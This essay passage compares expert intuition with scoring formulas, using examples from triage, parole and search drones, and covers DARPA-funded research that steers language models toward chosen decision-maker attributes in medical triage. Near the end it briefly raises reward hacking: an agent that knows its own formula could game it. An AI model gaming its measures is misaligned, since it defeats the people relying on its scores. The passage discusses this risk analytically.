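Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether the conditions hold. In the self-injury trial, therapists' confidence was not detectably related to their accuracy, and neither increased as they treated more patients. Skill also varies between tasks within a profession. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

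The search drone crew's intuition about crashes probably deserves more trust than its intuition about where people are. Pilots learn at once if a gust nearly brings the drone down. But when a search finds nothing, the crew may not learn for days whether the drone flew past the person or the person was somewhere else.

Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to outperform people in two opposite settings. When cues are weak, formulas do better because they use them consistently. When events are almost entirely predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, people do worse because their attention sometimes lapses. Building a formula requires, among other things, a trustworthy list of attributes, a measurable result, many similar past cases and circumstances that aren't about to change. Kahneman and Klein also wanted people to supervise the formula, but warned that operators become less watchful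 when a machine is in charge.

### Triage without a right answer

All these comparisons need an outcome that shows which side was right. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on decisions without such an outcome through its In the Moment programme. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built a set of scenarios about medical triage (deciding whom to treat first) and labelled the possible choices with attributes of the people who might make them. They then steered models such as Llama 2 and Mistral towards particular attributes, using written instructions without example decisions. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current one would do.

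*ALIGN* (2025) lists the six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing care already begun, moral desert and doing the most good overall. In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both wounded. Without special instructions, the model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to give weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's "moral merit".

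A point table could produce the same change, and it would also show how much merit counts relative to urgency. Suppose the thief scores 8 for urgency and 0 for moral merit, while the other person scores 5 and 10. If urgency has a weight of 1, the second person goes first once the weight on merit is above 0.3. Anyone reading the table can see that a weight of 0.5 lets merit offset up to five points of urgency, and can object. An instruction to value moral desert doesn't include such a figure, so the designer has to find it by trying many cases.

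*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), a later paper from the same programme, studies a different kind of choice. Work of this kind measures whether a system decides as a chosen type of person would. A high score would show that the system imitates that type of person well, but not that such a person makes good decisions.

### From predicting to acting

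Most of the evidence for tallies concerns cases that stay the same whoever judges them. For example, a prisoner's record doesn't change when someone adds up its 21 facts. But a scoring agent uses its total to choose an action, which affects what happens next and what the agent can learn from it.

Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, pays it less attention, receives a small tip and concludes that he was right. A drone that learns from its own flights can make a similar mistake. If it starts with too low an estimate for the gorge, it searches elsewhere and never makes the flights that would correct the estimate. Some agents receive bonuses for trying uncertain options, which reduces this problem, but each trial flight takes time and risks losing the drone.

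Formulas also go out of date as the world changes. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, while medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they stop working well. An agent's own actions can speed up this change. If drones search the gorge every weekend and hikers come to expect it, more hikers may go there, and the old counts would no longer apply.

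The prisoners Burgess studied probably didn't know which facts earned points. If they had known that a job counted, some might have arranged one in name only. A scoring agent has the formula from the start, so reward hacking is a risk the parole studies didn't test.

A better test for the search drone would therefore compare whole missions instead of single predictions. The rescue service could randomly assign similar searches to the agent, to a crew, or to an agent that a crew may overrule, and count the people found and the drones lost. It would also need to record the crew's decisions to overrule separately, as Meehl advised, because a good average for the third group wouldn't show whether overruling the agent had helped.
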